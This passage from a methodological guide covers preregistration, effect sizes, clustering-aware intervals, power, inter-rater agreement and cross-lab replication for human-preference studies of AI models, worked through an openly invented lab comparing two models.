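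Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Claesen and colleagues checked early papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded seven plans that lacked basic details, such as a statistical analysis or a sample size, and four that they couldn't identify with certainty. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans throughout, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that wasn't fully disclosed. The raters gave authors the benefit of the doubt where a plan was ambiguous, so the true number of deviations may be higher. These papers date from 2015 to 2017, when preregistration was new to psychologists, but the results of later reviews are not much better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of its small sample either kept to the plan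 or disclosed all changes. In sports science, more than two thirds of preregistered studies contained a hypothesis missing from the plan.

Preregistration therefore seems to help when the plan is specific and somebody compares it with the paper. Reviewers of registered reports do this as part of their job. For other studies, software such as *RegCheck* (2026) could help users make the comparison with less work.

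### Weak theory and exploration

A detailed plan can't fix a badly chosen measure. Even if the invented lab followed its plan exactly, its question would still measure only a preference. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* goes further and argues that after more than half a century the epistemic purpose of preregistration is still unclear. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) points out that a researcher may try two departures from the plan and report only the one that gives a significant result, and that comparing the plan with the published study won't uncover the other. It recommends critical discussion of the theory and evidence, so that readers can work out which missing results would matter.

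That discussion is necessary, but a preregistered plan makes it easier. If the plan names fit with values as the main outcome, a reader can ask what happened to it. The plan also shows which predictions the lab made before it had the data. Writing it may also help the lab notice that its question doesn't match its claim while it can still change the question.

Preregistration may discourage exploration if researchers fear that unplanned findings will look suspect. This worry is more serious for alignment research than for established fields, because alignment researchers are still working out what to measure. Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it, and that a surprise confirmed in a preregistered follow-up is more credible than one presented as if it had been predicted. According to *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025), some economists think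 researchers shouldn't report unplanned results at all, while others accept them with a clear label. The paper proposes statistical adjustments for selective reporting instead. Labelling is the better default for studies of people, because leaving out unplanned results would waste data that participants spent time providing.

A study can also be exploratory throughout. Claesen and colleagues didn't preregister their audit of preregistrations, but they said so and listed the measures they had dropped or changed.

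### A preregistration for the invented study

The lab and all the details of this plan are invented. The lab could have filed the plan after generating the replies and before recruiting anyone for the main study.

| Item | Plan, filed on 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Twenty people, who will not take part again, tried the task. They chose B in 104 of 200 comparisons. We reworded the attention check and changed nothing else. |
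| Hypothesis | Participants will choose B's replies in more than half of comparisons. |
| Materials | We attach the ten prompts and all 20 replies. We generated one reply per model for each prompt and edited none. We tuned only one version of B. |
| Sample | We will enrol 300 adults from one online platform and then stop. We will not look at their choices before that. |
| Question | "Which reply do you prefer?", with no option for a tie. |
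| Main outcome | B's share of all choices, with each choice counting equally. Choices on repeated prompts do not count. |
| Test | Two-sided, at the 5% level, allowing for dependence among choices by the same person or on the same prompt. |
| Exclusions | We will exclude anyone who fails the attention check, finishes in under four minutes or fails the platform's bot check. We will also report the result for everyone. |
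| Missing data | If a reply fails to display, we will drop that comparison and keep the participant. |
| Secondary outcome | The share of repeated choices that match the first. |
| Exploratory | B's share by prompt, by participants' age and by difference in reply length. |
| Claim | We will describe the result as a preference between these replies, not as better alignment. |
| Deviations | We will list each one with its date and reason, say whether we had seen results, and give the result under this plan where possible. |

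With this plan on file, the lab would have to report the result for all 300 people alongside its 55% figure. It could still report that B did best among participants under 35, but only as a hypothesis for the next study to test.

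## Reporting effect sizes and uncertainty

In its preregistered plan, the invented lab committed to testing B's 55% share in a way that allows for dependence among choices by the same person or on the same prompt. To report the result, the lab needs an effect size (the magnitude of a difference or relationship) and an interval showing how far that figure might be from the true value. Both are easy to get wrong when a few hundred people judge a handful of prompts.

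### An effect size for each outcome

For paired choices, the simplest effect size is the share of choices each model receives. Statistical models of choices usually work with odds, the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other. With 55% of choices, model B has odds of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. An even split has odds of 1, so B's odds ratio against an even split is also 1.22. Readers can mistake this for 22% more people choosing B than in an even split, when B's share is only five points above half.

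Odds ratios are more useful for comparing groups. Participants under 35 chose B 60% of the time and older participants 43%, so the younger group's odds of choosing B are about twice the older group's (1.50 against 0.75). The online guide *Reporting Effect Sizes* advises authors to define the direction of a comparison. The direction matters here because the same result is 1.22 for B over A and 0.82 for A over B.

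For ratings, authors should first report the raw difference in the scale's own units, because it is easy to picture. Teng and colleagues' lenient chatbot lowered ratings by half a point on a nine-point scale. Cohen's d, which expresses the same difference in standard deviations, lets readers compare results from nine-point and seven-point scales, but it depends on how much ratings vary within the sample. A half-point fall is a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.25 if it is 2.

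Effect sizes also depend on which standard deviation is used. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) distinguishes d_s, for two groups of people, from d_z, for two ratings by the same people. d_s is the difference between the group means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings, while d_z is the mean change in people's ratings divided by the standard deviation of those changes. Papers often call both "Cohen's d", and Teng and colleagues' statistics could yield either 0.49 or 0.85 depending on which is calculated. Readers can calculate either version if a paper reports the means, the standard deviations, the number of people and the correlation between the two ratings.

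Cohen's labels for values of d (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) don't show whether an effect matters. Lakens calls them arbitrary and gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides with a d of only 0.1.

Comparing averages can also miss the finding. Suppose everyone rates model A's respect for their values at 5 out of 9, while half rate model B at 1 and half at 9. The averages are equal and d is zero, yet B is unacceptable to half its users. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) examine an overlapping index, which measures the area that two distributions share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions. In their simulations, the index was only moderately correlated with d (0.43 to 0.58), so it captures information that d does not. It was less reliable when the two populations were the same. A histogram of each model's ratings would show the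 split more directly than any index.

For choices, the equivalent is to report how much B's share varies between people and between prompts. If B's share is 55% because 24 of the 240 people always chose B and the rest had no preference, the standard deviation between people is 15 points. If everyone chose B on one of the ten prompts and split evenly on the other nine, the share is still 55%, but the 15-point standard deviation is between prompts.

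### Turning 55% into a standardised difference

A researcher who wants to compare the invented study with one that used ratings has to convert the share into d. *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes*, from the statistics project easystats, gives the probability that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from the other as Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 0.55 therefore corresponds to a d of √2 × 0.126, or about 0.18.

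This calculation of d treats each choice as a comparison of two hidden scores, one for each reply. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, that they are uncorrelated, and that participants always pick the reply with the higher score. The assumption that the scores are uncorrelated is doubtful, because someone who finds a question interesting may like both replies. If the correlation is 0.5, d falls to 0.13.

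*Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios* gives another common formula, which multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π and produces 0.11 here. That formula is meant for comparing two groups on a continuous outcome split into two categories, such as blood counts above and below a threshold, which is a different design from a paired choice. A later review could therefore report the same 55% as 0.11, 0.13 or 0.18. The lab should always report the share and the counts, and name the formula if it also reports a d.

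### How certain the 55% is

If all 2,400 choices are independent, the standard error of the 55% share is √(0.55 × 0.45/2,400), or 1.0 percentage point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 53.0% to 57.0%.

But each participant made ten choices, and someone who likes B's style will tend to pick B repeatedly. This dependence is called clustering. Suppose the correlation between two choices by the same person, called the intraclass correlation (ICC), is 0.2. Clustering then inflates the variance by a factor called the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of choices per person. With ten choices each, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 2,400 choices carry as much information as 857 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.8, to 1.7 points, and the interval becomes 51.7% to 58.3%.

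Choices also cluster by prompt. Suppose B's true share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average over ten prompts then has a variance of 0.10²/10, or 0.001. Adding the variance from the previous step (0.00029) gives a total of 0.00129, which is a standard error of 3.6 points.

| What the calculation allows for | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
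| Nothing: every choice is independent | 1.0 points | 53.0% to 57.0% |
| Clustering by person | 1.7 points | 51.7% to 58.3% |
| Clustering by person and prompt, 10 prompts | 3.6 points | About 48% to 62% |
| The same, with the choices spread over 40 prompts | 2.3 points | About 50.5% to 59.5% |

The lab preregistered the test in the third row. Its p-value is about 0.16, so the lab can't rule out that the two models are equally popular. Under the first row's assumption, p would have been below 0.00001.

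The prompts matter so much because 240 choices share each one. A standard deviation of 10 points gives a correlation of only 0.04 between choices on the same prompt, but the design effect multiplies that correlation by 239. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in language models' judgments, shows the same effect in real data. It had 8,387 observations on 63 items, but a correlation of 0.066 within items made them equivalent to about 870 independent observations.

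Even with an unlimited number of participants, the invented study's interval would run from about 49% to 61% if it used only ten prompts. In the last row of the table, each person still judges ten prompts, but the lab draws them from a set of 40, which narrows the interval without requiring more choices.

These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes equal numbers of choices and the same correlation for everyone. It also counts a little of the variation between prompts twice, which barely changes the result. A more serious problem is that the lab would have to estimate the variation between prompts from only ten prompts. Allowing for that widens the third interval to roughly 47% to 63%. The calculation also treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger set, although the lab wrote them itself. Because the lab generated one reply per model for each prompt, the 10 points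 include chance variation in the replies as well as differences between the prompts.

If a lab's claim covers only these ten prompts and 20 replies, it can leave out the variation between prompts and report the interval of 51.7% to 58.3%. A claim about how A and B compare on everyday dilemmas in general needs the wider interval.

### A model for people and prompts together

A mixed-effects model does this calculation properly. For participant i and prompt j, with p as the probability of choosing B, it is:

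log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ

β₀ is B's general advantage in log-odds. Each participant has an individual leaning towards or away from B, uᵢ, and each prompt has its own, vⱼ. The model assumes that both sets of leanings are normally distributed around zero and estimates how widely each varies. Statisticians call these crossed random effects, because every person can meet every prompt. Running one analysis by person and another by prompt is no substitute. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, that approach doesn't keep false positives at their stated rate.

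In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students chose between pairs of short stories by different models. They preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 60% of 140 votes. Treating the votes as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68%, a clear preference for GPT-5. A crossed model, which allows for clustering by both reader and story pair, gives 43% to 78%, so the data are also consistent with no preference. Across all 18 combinations of model pair and question, the crossed model's intervals excluded 50% in five, compared with ten for a cruder method that allowed for clustering by story pair but not by reader.

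The study's estimates also suggest that the figures assumed for the invented study are realistic, though they slightly overstate how much people differ. For overall preference, the variation between readers implies a within-person correlation of very roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but seven readers are too few to estimate it precisely. In two of the three model pairings, the software estimated the variation between story pairs at exactly zero, which usually means there were too few data to estimate it, as the paper rightly states.

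In these models, converting β₀ back to a percentage gives the share for a typical person on a typical prompt, which would be about 56% in the invented study. The lab has to average the model's predictions over people and prompts to match the observed 55%. A paper should state which figure it reports, because readers can confuse the two.

Ignoring clustering inflates the degrees of freedom and makes a significant result easier to reach, but researchers sometimes claim the opposite. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited the values in 837 model replies and found a correlation of 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. It describes its original test, which ignored this correlation, as conservative, arguing that the inflated degrees of freedom make a significant result harder to reach. The test statistic was 15.65 in the original analysis and between 3.86 and 6.81 in the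 mixed models. These figures aren't fully comparable, since the second range covers only Claude, but they don't support calling the original test conservative. The main finding still held.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) estimated how significance tests change when they ignore which person gave each rating. It simulated a comparison between two models, based on real safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. For a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

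Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, advice that fits the usual dataset, with many items and three to five ratings of each. The invented lab has 240 people on each of ten prompts, so it needs more prompts rather than more raters.

When a study compares more than two systems, a single statistical model can cover them all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this for six language models, with questions as a random effect, and finds that it can change which ranking claims are believable. The paper's first attempt specified the random effects incorrectly, which is a good reason to publish the statistical model's formula.

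### Power and the smallest effect worth detecting

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Lakens points out that combining 80% power with a 5% significance level means treating a false positive as four times as serious as a missed effect. A lab testing whether a system harms people may disagree with that weighting.

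A power analysis starts with the smallest effect worth detecting, which researchers can't determine from statistics. The hypothetical lab might decide that tuning is worth its cost only if B wins at least 55% of choices. It shouldn't take this figure from its pilot, in which 20 people chose B in 104 of 200 comparisons, because the pilot estimate is too imprecise. Even if those choices were independent, the 95% interval around 52% would run from 45% to 59%.

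The smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. If the lab ignores clustering, it will think it can detect a lead of 2.9 points over an even split. The real figure for ten prompts is 10 points, and the study's chance of detecting a true share of 55% is only about 29%. Reaching 80% takes a different design, with each person again judging ten prompts:

| Prompts in the full set | People needed to detect a 55% share |
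|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 40 | About 1,000 |
| 100 | About 320 |
| 200 | About 260 |

Writing 60 more prompts is much cheaper than recruiting 680 more people. Few labs will notice this. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers on text generation and found that none used a power analysis to set its sample size.

The calculation requires estimates from earlier studies of how much choices vary between people and between prompts. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* works through an example in which participants accounted for 29% of the random variance, items for 6% and the residual for 65%. Alignment researchers rarely have such estimates, so every paper that reports its own helps other labs plan their studies.

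Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of evaluation research, lists this among the field's long-standing concerns. With ten prompts, B's share is significant only if it reaches about 57%. If the true share is 52%, any significant result in B's favour will exaggerate its two-point lead over 50% by a factor of at least 3.5.

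### Claiming that there is no difference

The hypothetical lab can't report that A and B are equally good based on a non-significant result, because the interval of 48% to 62% is compatible with both equality and a large lead for B.

Equivalence tests are designed for this kind of claim. Researchers first fix the range of differences too small to matter, then conclude equivalence if the whole 90% interval falls inside it. The level is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Suppose the lab had declared in advance that any share between 45% and 55% counts as a tie, and B then received 51%. With ten prompts, the 90% interval would be 45.1% to 56.9%, so the result would be inconclusive. With 40 prompts, it would be 47.2% to 54.8%, and the lab could claim equivalence to within five points.

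A lab has to set the range before seeing the results, because afterwards it can always make the range wide enough to include them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, whose true difference is known to be zero. Alignment labs could copy this second check by including some pairs in which both replies come from A. If the lab randomly labels the two replies "A" and "B", the share should average 50%, and a method that often finds a winner is understating its uncertainty.

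### Several outcomes and subgroups

A lab that tests several outcomes can correct for the extra risk of a false positive. Suppose the lab's five outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.039 and 0.20. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, compares each with 0.05/5, or 0.01, and only the first passes. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here it keeps two results. Because it gives the same protection against false positives, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

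The Benjamini-Hochberg method accepts four results. Its aim is looser: it limits the expected proportion of false findings among the results it accepts, which suits a search for leads better than a final test. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers both Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg for comparisons between models and applies them to every comparison it runs, including any the user might not report. A single preregistered main outcome needs no correction. The intervals in the short-story study are labeled as uncorrected, so readers can work out that about one of the 18 would exclude 50% by chance alone.

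Comparing subgroups can lead to a different mistake. Suppose the invented lab had 120 men, who chose B 56% of the time, and 120 women, who chose it 54% of the time. Allowing for clustering by person, the interval is 51.3% to 60.7% for men and 49.3% to 58.7% for women. The difference between them is two percentage points, with an interval from −5 to 9, so there is no evidence that men and women differ. The lab might still report that men prefer B and women don't, because only the men's interval excludes 50%.

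An interaction test is the right way to check whether the effect differs between the groups. In the invented study's age data, B's share is 17 points higher among participants under 35 than among older participants, with an interval of about 10 to 24 points. This difference is much clearer than the overall result. Both age groups saw the same prompts, so an unusually good reply from B raises its share in both and largely cancels out of the comparison. The comparison is still exploratory.

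Detecting an interaction usually takes a large sample. If we allow only for clustering by person, the invented study could detect an overall lead of 4.8 points, but it could detect a difference in that lead between two equal halves of the sample only if the difference were 9.5 points or more. Authors should report the numbers for each subgroup even when the interaction is not significant, because other labs may have the same groups.

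### Agreement coefficients and real disagreement

Like Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, but it works for any number of raters, for choices or ratings, and with missing data. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as much as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that.

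In the invented study, two random participants pick the same reply to a prompt 52.5% of the time. They would match 50.5% of the time by chance (0.55² + 0.45²). Alpha is therefore 1 − 47.5/49.5, or 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, and a reviewer who applied that rule would reject the data.

A low alpha can mean different things depending on what annotators were asked. If they are checking whether a reply contains a false statement, there is a correct answer, and an alpha of 0.04 points to careless work or bad instructions. If they are saying which reply they prefer, they may just have different preferences. Mei and colleagues warn that agreement scores mix these two kinds of disagreement, so alpha alone can't separate them.

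Repeating questions can help distinguish disagreement between participants from random responding. Participants in the invented study matched their own earlier choice 70% of the time, far more often than they matched one another. Random clicking would put both rates at about 50%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between people that last for at least one session.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* found an average alpha of 0.070 and argues that this low agreement reflects real differences in taste. Some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. All seven readers agreed on three of the 60 story pairs, which the paper takes as a sign that they could recognise a clear difference in quality. But coin flips would produce one unanimous pair on average, and three or more about 7% of the time. The paper also shows that readers' overall choices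 matched their answers on particular qualities, such as how engaging a story was. Someone who picked a story at random and then ticked it for every quality would look just as consistent. The best evidence is the spread between readers, since one preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of the 60 pairs and another in 37%, a gap too wide to be explained by chance. Showing readers some pairs twice would have tested the argument directly.

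Alpha also depends on which items people judge. In an earlier study with the same rubric, which mixed good stories with poor ones, the average of five readers had a reliability of 0.60. When all the stories were by strong models, the equivalent figure was about 0.27. As models improve and their replies become harder to tell apart, agreement will fall even if annotators work just as carefully. Alpha also depends on how the answers are coded: the alpha of 0.070 falls to 0.048 if the calculation counts votes by model instead of by position on the screen.

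A group's average can be reliable even when individuals agree little with each other. As *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) explains, an average becomes more reliable as more people contribute to it. With an alpha of 0.04 and 240 people per prompt, the invented lab's ranking of its ten prompts by B's share would have a reliability of about 0.91. The lab can therefore tell precisely which prompts divide people, which may be the more useful result for research on values. Authors should report alpha alongside the raw agreement rate, the share for each prompt and the rate at which people repeat their own choices.

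### What JARS requires

JARS covers most of the reporting in this section. Under APA's table for all studies with new data, authors should explain how they set the sample size, whether by a power analysis or by the precision they wanted. For each outcome, they should report the number of cases, the mean and the standard deviation, for the whole sample and for each subgroup. They should give the result of every test with an exact p-value and, wherever possible, an effect size and confidence interval. They should also say how they guarded against false positives across multiple tests and which analyses were unplanned. If they fit a hierarchical model, such as a mixed-effects model, they should describe it in detail, name the software and report any failure to converge.

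The table was written for studies in which people are the sample. It has no item on how many prompts a study used or whether its interval accounts for clustering by prompt. JARS calls for authors to report problems with their statistical assumptions, but a lab that hasn't noticed the clustering won't report it. The lab could report an interval of 53.0% to 57.0% and believe it had met the standard. The table also has no item on releasing data.

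Alignment researchers therefore need a few additions to make a result usable by others, including anyone who wants to combine it with another lab's:

| What to report | In the invented study |
|---|---|
| Counts as well as percentages | B won 1,320 of 2,400 choices, with the count for each prompt |
| The interval and what it allows for | About 48% to 62%, allowing for people and prompts |
| Variation between people and prompts | A correlation of 0.2 within people, and a standard deviation of 10 points between prompts |
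| The model's formula, software and any warnings | The equation above, with the code |
| Any conversion, with its formula | d of about 0.18, from Φ(d/√2) |
| The smallest effect worth detecting, and the power to find it | A 55% share, with power of about 29% |
| One row of data for each judgment | 3,000 rows for all 300 people enrolled, plus the repeated choices |

The last item, the data file, can make up for gaps in most of the others. Each row should hold codes for the participant, the prompt and the two replies, along with each reply's position, the choice, the time taken, and whether the choice was a repeat or came from a participant the lab excluded. With this file, another researcher can fit a different model, apply a different exclusion rule or calculate an effect size that the authors didn't think of.

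Each participant must have the same code across rows. Pandita and colleagues found few datasets with such codes, and without them nobody can tell whether ten choices came from one person or ten.

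## Making results comparable and repeatable across labs

Another lab can use the data file from the invented study to check how the original lab arrived at 55%, but not to find out whether other people would make the same choices or whether B would still win on other prompts. The original report has to supply different information for each of these checks.

### Rerunning an analysis, repeating a study, testing a claim

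Reproduction means rerunning an analysis on the same data, and replication means collecting new data to test the same claim. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* adds a third term, robustness, for whether a different analysis of the same data gives the same answer. In a close replication, researchers keep the original materials and procedure and change only the participants. Other replications test the claim with new materials, such as other prompts or a newer model.

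| Check | What it can reveal | What the original report must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Errors in calculation or reporting | One row of data per judgment, the code and the exclusion rules |
| Close replication | Whether the result depended on chance or on the particular participants | The replies themselves, the exact question, screenshots, and how the lab recruited and screened people |
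| Replication with new materials | Whether the claim holds beyond the original prompts and models | The claim and its limits, how the lab chose its prompts, and which features of them matter |

Authors often leave out the last item in the table. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues point out in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) that no replication is exact. They imagine repeating an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as its example. The new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on why the original used him. A lab repeating the invented study has to make the same kind of decision about its prompts and models. The original authors can help by saying what they think the result depends on.

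Even reproduction often fails because the data are unavailable. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, also from 2026, examined 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Only 144 had available data, and the researchers could rebuild the data for another 38. Of the 143 datasets they assessed, about 54% gave exactly the published result.

### ReproHum and the missing details

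Researchers in natural language processing often ask people to rate or compare the output of language systems, so their experience is the best guide to how repeatable alignment experiments are likely to be. The ReproHum project set out to have several labs repeat a set of these evaluations and learn what makes them repeatable. (It calls this "reproduction", although the labs collect new data.) *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the original plan failed.

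| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by searching a leading conference and journal, 2018 to 2022 | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Author replied to an email | 45 |
| Author supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| Complete details for at least one experiment | 15 |

Of the 116 suitable papers, 59 didn't make clear how many people took part and 37 didn't make clear what kind of people they were. Fewer than 5% could be repeated from public information alone. Authors who replied but couldn't help had usually left the graduate position in which they did the work, and nobody had kept the files. Some companies refused for business reasons. The paper's headline figure of 13% usable papers is 15 out of the 116. Those 15 are 8% of all 177 papers, although some of the excluded papers had no human evaluation to repeat.

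The project then chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them during preparation. Belz and colleagues saw little sense in copying a flawed experiment, and thought that correcting it would mean no longer repeating the original. They decided instead to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two labs run the new version. These papers are several years old, and the sample leaves out evaluations that needed specialists or cost more than $2,000. But an alignment lab is just as likely to lose files when a student leaves.

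Later rounds had better information, because the organisers used experiments whose authors had agreed to help. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments. Five of the eight ranked the systems in exactly the original order. In one of the other three, the two original evaluators had found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' scientific definitions, while the new pair found them in 57%, 51% and 54%. For another experiment, one lab confirmed which of two summarising systems was better and a second lab found the opposite.

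In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser failed to repeat a result on the fluency of generated text. Even with the original authors' help, they had limited information about the study, no access to its pool of participants and no individual responses, so they couldn't tell whether different people or a different procedure had changed the result.

Across the 26 experiments repeated from 2023 to 2025, results tended to be closer when more people took part and when participants compared outputs instead of scoring each one. Of the nine experiments with the closest results, seven gave people three answer options or fewer. This is encouraging for paired choices, but part of the pattern may come from how the project measures closeness. Its main statistic is the standard deviation of the labs' scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. A value up to about 10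 counts as good, and one above about 30 counts as poor. If one lab finds that 1% of a model's replies are harmful and another finds 3%, the statistic is about 100, which is poor. If they report the harmless replies instead, at 99% and 97%, it is about 2, which is good. Alignment labs would do better to report the difference in percentage points with its interval.

When results from repeat experiments differed from the original, Belz and colleagues also had language models rate the same items, and in two of three cases the models' ratings supported the original ranking. This is a reasonable way to check a definition for errors, but it would be circular in research on whether models share people's values.

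### Replication in the social and behavioural sciences

The largest recent evidence comes from Tyner and colleagues, who attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from psychology to economics. The replication teams used original materials where they could get them. Independent reviewers, sometimes joined by an original author, checked each plan before the team preregistered it. A typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

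Replications found a statistically significant result with the same pattern for 49% of papers and 55% of claims. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, that is a drop from about half a standard deviation to a fifth.

Some of the drop was predictable, because the project replicated only positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to report one. But about 90% of the results in a subsample of the papers were significant, so the project's own selection can't have excluded many. Selection before publication probably matters more. The replicated papers were also not a random sample of the literature, because the project completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, and which ones depended on cost and on which researchers were available. None of the papers could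 have tested a modern chatbot, so the 49% isn't an estimate for alignment research, but it is still a good reason not to plan a replication around the original effect size. If B's lead in the invented study shrank in the same proportion, from five points to two, a lab would need about 200 prompts to detect it reliably, however many people it recruited.

A replication can differ from the original in how it recruits participants without anyone noticing. Psychologists tested whether this matters by advertising the same studies to North American students in two ways. One advertisement stressed course credit and a cash draw, and the other stressed that the study was interesting and worthwhile. Students who answered the reward advertisement were slightly more materialistic and finished faster. In one replication, resentment about having less money than others predicted a desire for luxury spending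 about twice as strongly in this group as in the other.

The evidence that the advertisement affects results is modest. Four of the six replicated findings showed no clear dependence on it, and one of the two that did relied on a one-sided test. Still, a more materialistic sample might alter the results of most psychology experiments indirectly, and because materialism is itself a value, it directly alters what researchers measure when they study what people consider important. Alignment papers should therefore include the text of the advertisement, which takes little effort to report.

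### Two labs, 55% and 49%

Suppose a second lab repeats the invented study with its own participants and prompts. Lab 1 found that people chose B in 55% of comparisons (standard error 3.6 points), and Lab 2 finds 49% (standard error 3.0 points). Someone could easily report that Lab 2 failed to replicate Lab 1's result.

The labs' results differ by 6 points, with a standard error of √(3.6² + 3.0²), or 4.7 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 15 points. B may have done equally well in both labs, or much better in Lab 1. Neither lab's result is significant on its own. Even if Lab 1 had found a significant 58% (interval 51% to 65%), the interval for the difference from Lab 2's 49% would run from about 0 to 18 points, just including zero. As with the men and women in the subgroup example, a significant result and a non-significant one don't contradict each other.

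Whether Lab 2 "replicated" the finding depends on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table shows six of these criteria applied to the two invented labs. This is only an illustration, because Lab 1's result wasn't significant and their project would not have selected it.

| Criterion for success | Papers that passed | Does Lab 2 pass? |
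|---|---|---|
| Both studies combined give a significant result in the original direction | 75% | No: 51.5%, interval 47% to 56% |
| The new effect is not clearly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% | No: that effect is a share of 55.5%, and Lab 2's 90% interval ends at 54% |
| The new result falls in the range predicted from both studies' uncertainty | 51% | Yes: 46% to 64% |
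| The new result is significant in the original direction | 49% | No |
| The new result falls inside the original 95% interval | 39% | Yes: 48% to 62% |
| The original result falls inside the new 95% interval | 29% | No, just: the interval ends at 54.9% |

The criteria for a successful replication measure different things. Combining the studies gives the highest success rate because it counts the original evidence again, and all the original results were positive. Checking whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's confidence interval gives the lowest rate, because this treats the original estimate as exact and large replications have narrow intervals. It also counts a replication as a failure if the effect is much larger than before. Not every criterion suits every type of analysis, so the rates come from somewhat different sets of papers. Because there are so many criteria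 to choose from, labs should preregister the one they will use.

Tyner and colleagues argue that whether any two studies match matters less as evidence accumulates. The usual way to accumulate evidence is to pool results, weighting each lab's result by one divided by its squared standard error. This gives Lab 1 41% of the weight and Lab 2 59%. The pooled share is 51.5%, with an interval of 47% to 56%, which is still inconclusive. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that most comparisons in large preference datasets have small margins and need far more judgments than researchers usually collect, so an inconclusive result often means the study was too small.

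This calculation assumes that both labs are estimating the same true share. Their participants, prompts and procedures differ, so the true shares probably do too. Chance alone would make the squared difference between the two results average 22 (3.6² + 3.0²), and the observed value is 36. Half of the excess is 7, which gives an estimated standard deviation between labs of √7, or 2.6 points. Allowing for this variation widens the pooled interval to about 46% to 58%. But two labs provide almost no information about how much labs vary in general. These results would be unsurprising whether the true standard deviation were zero or ten points.

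Adding labs lets researchers estimate how much results vary between labs, which adding participants in one lab can't do. Suppose ten labs, each with a standard error of 3 points, find an average of 52%, and the true shares vary between labs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% interval for the average is about 48% to 56%, but the true share in an eleventh lab could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. A developer deciding whether B will suit users in a new country needs the wider range.

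### What makes results comparable

Labs can pool results only if they measured the same thing. Converting a choice share and a score for perceived alignment to Cohen's d doesn't make them the same measure. To pool results, labs need to ask the same question, carefully translated, with the same answer options. They also need some evidence of measurement invariance between their groups.

Sharing prompts makes it much easier to tell whether labs differ. If Lab 2 had used Lab 1's prompts and replies, any oddity in them would have affected both labs and mostly cancelled out, as it did between the age groups. Clustering by person gives each lab a standard error of 1.7 points, so the six-point difference would have an interval of about 1 to 11 points, which would be good evidence that the participants or procedures differed. Because the labs used different prompts, nobody can separate the effect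 of Lab 2's participants from that of its prompts. But a pooled result from shared prompts is still weak evidence about other prompts, so each lab could use some shared prompts and some of its own.

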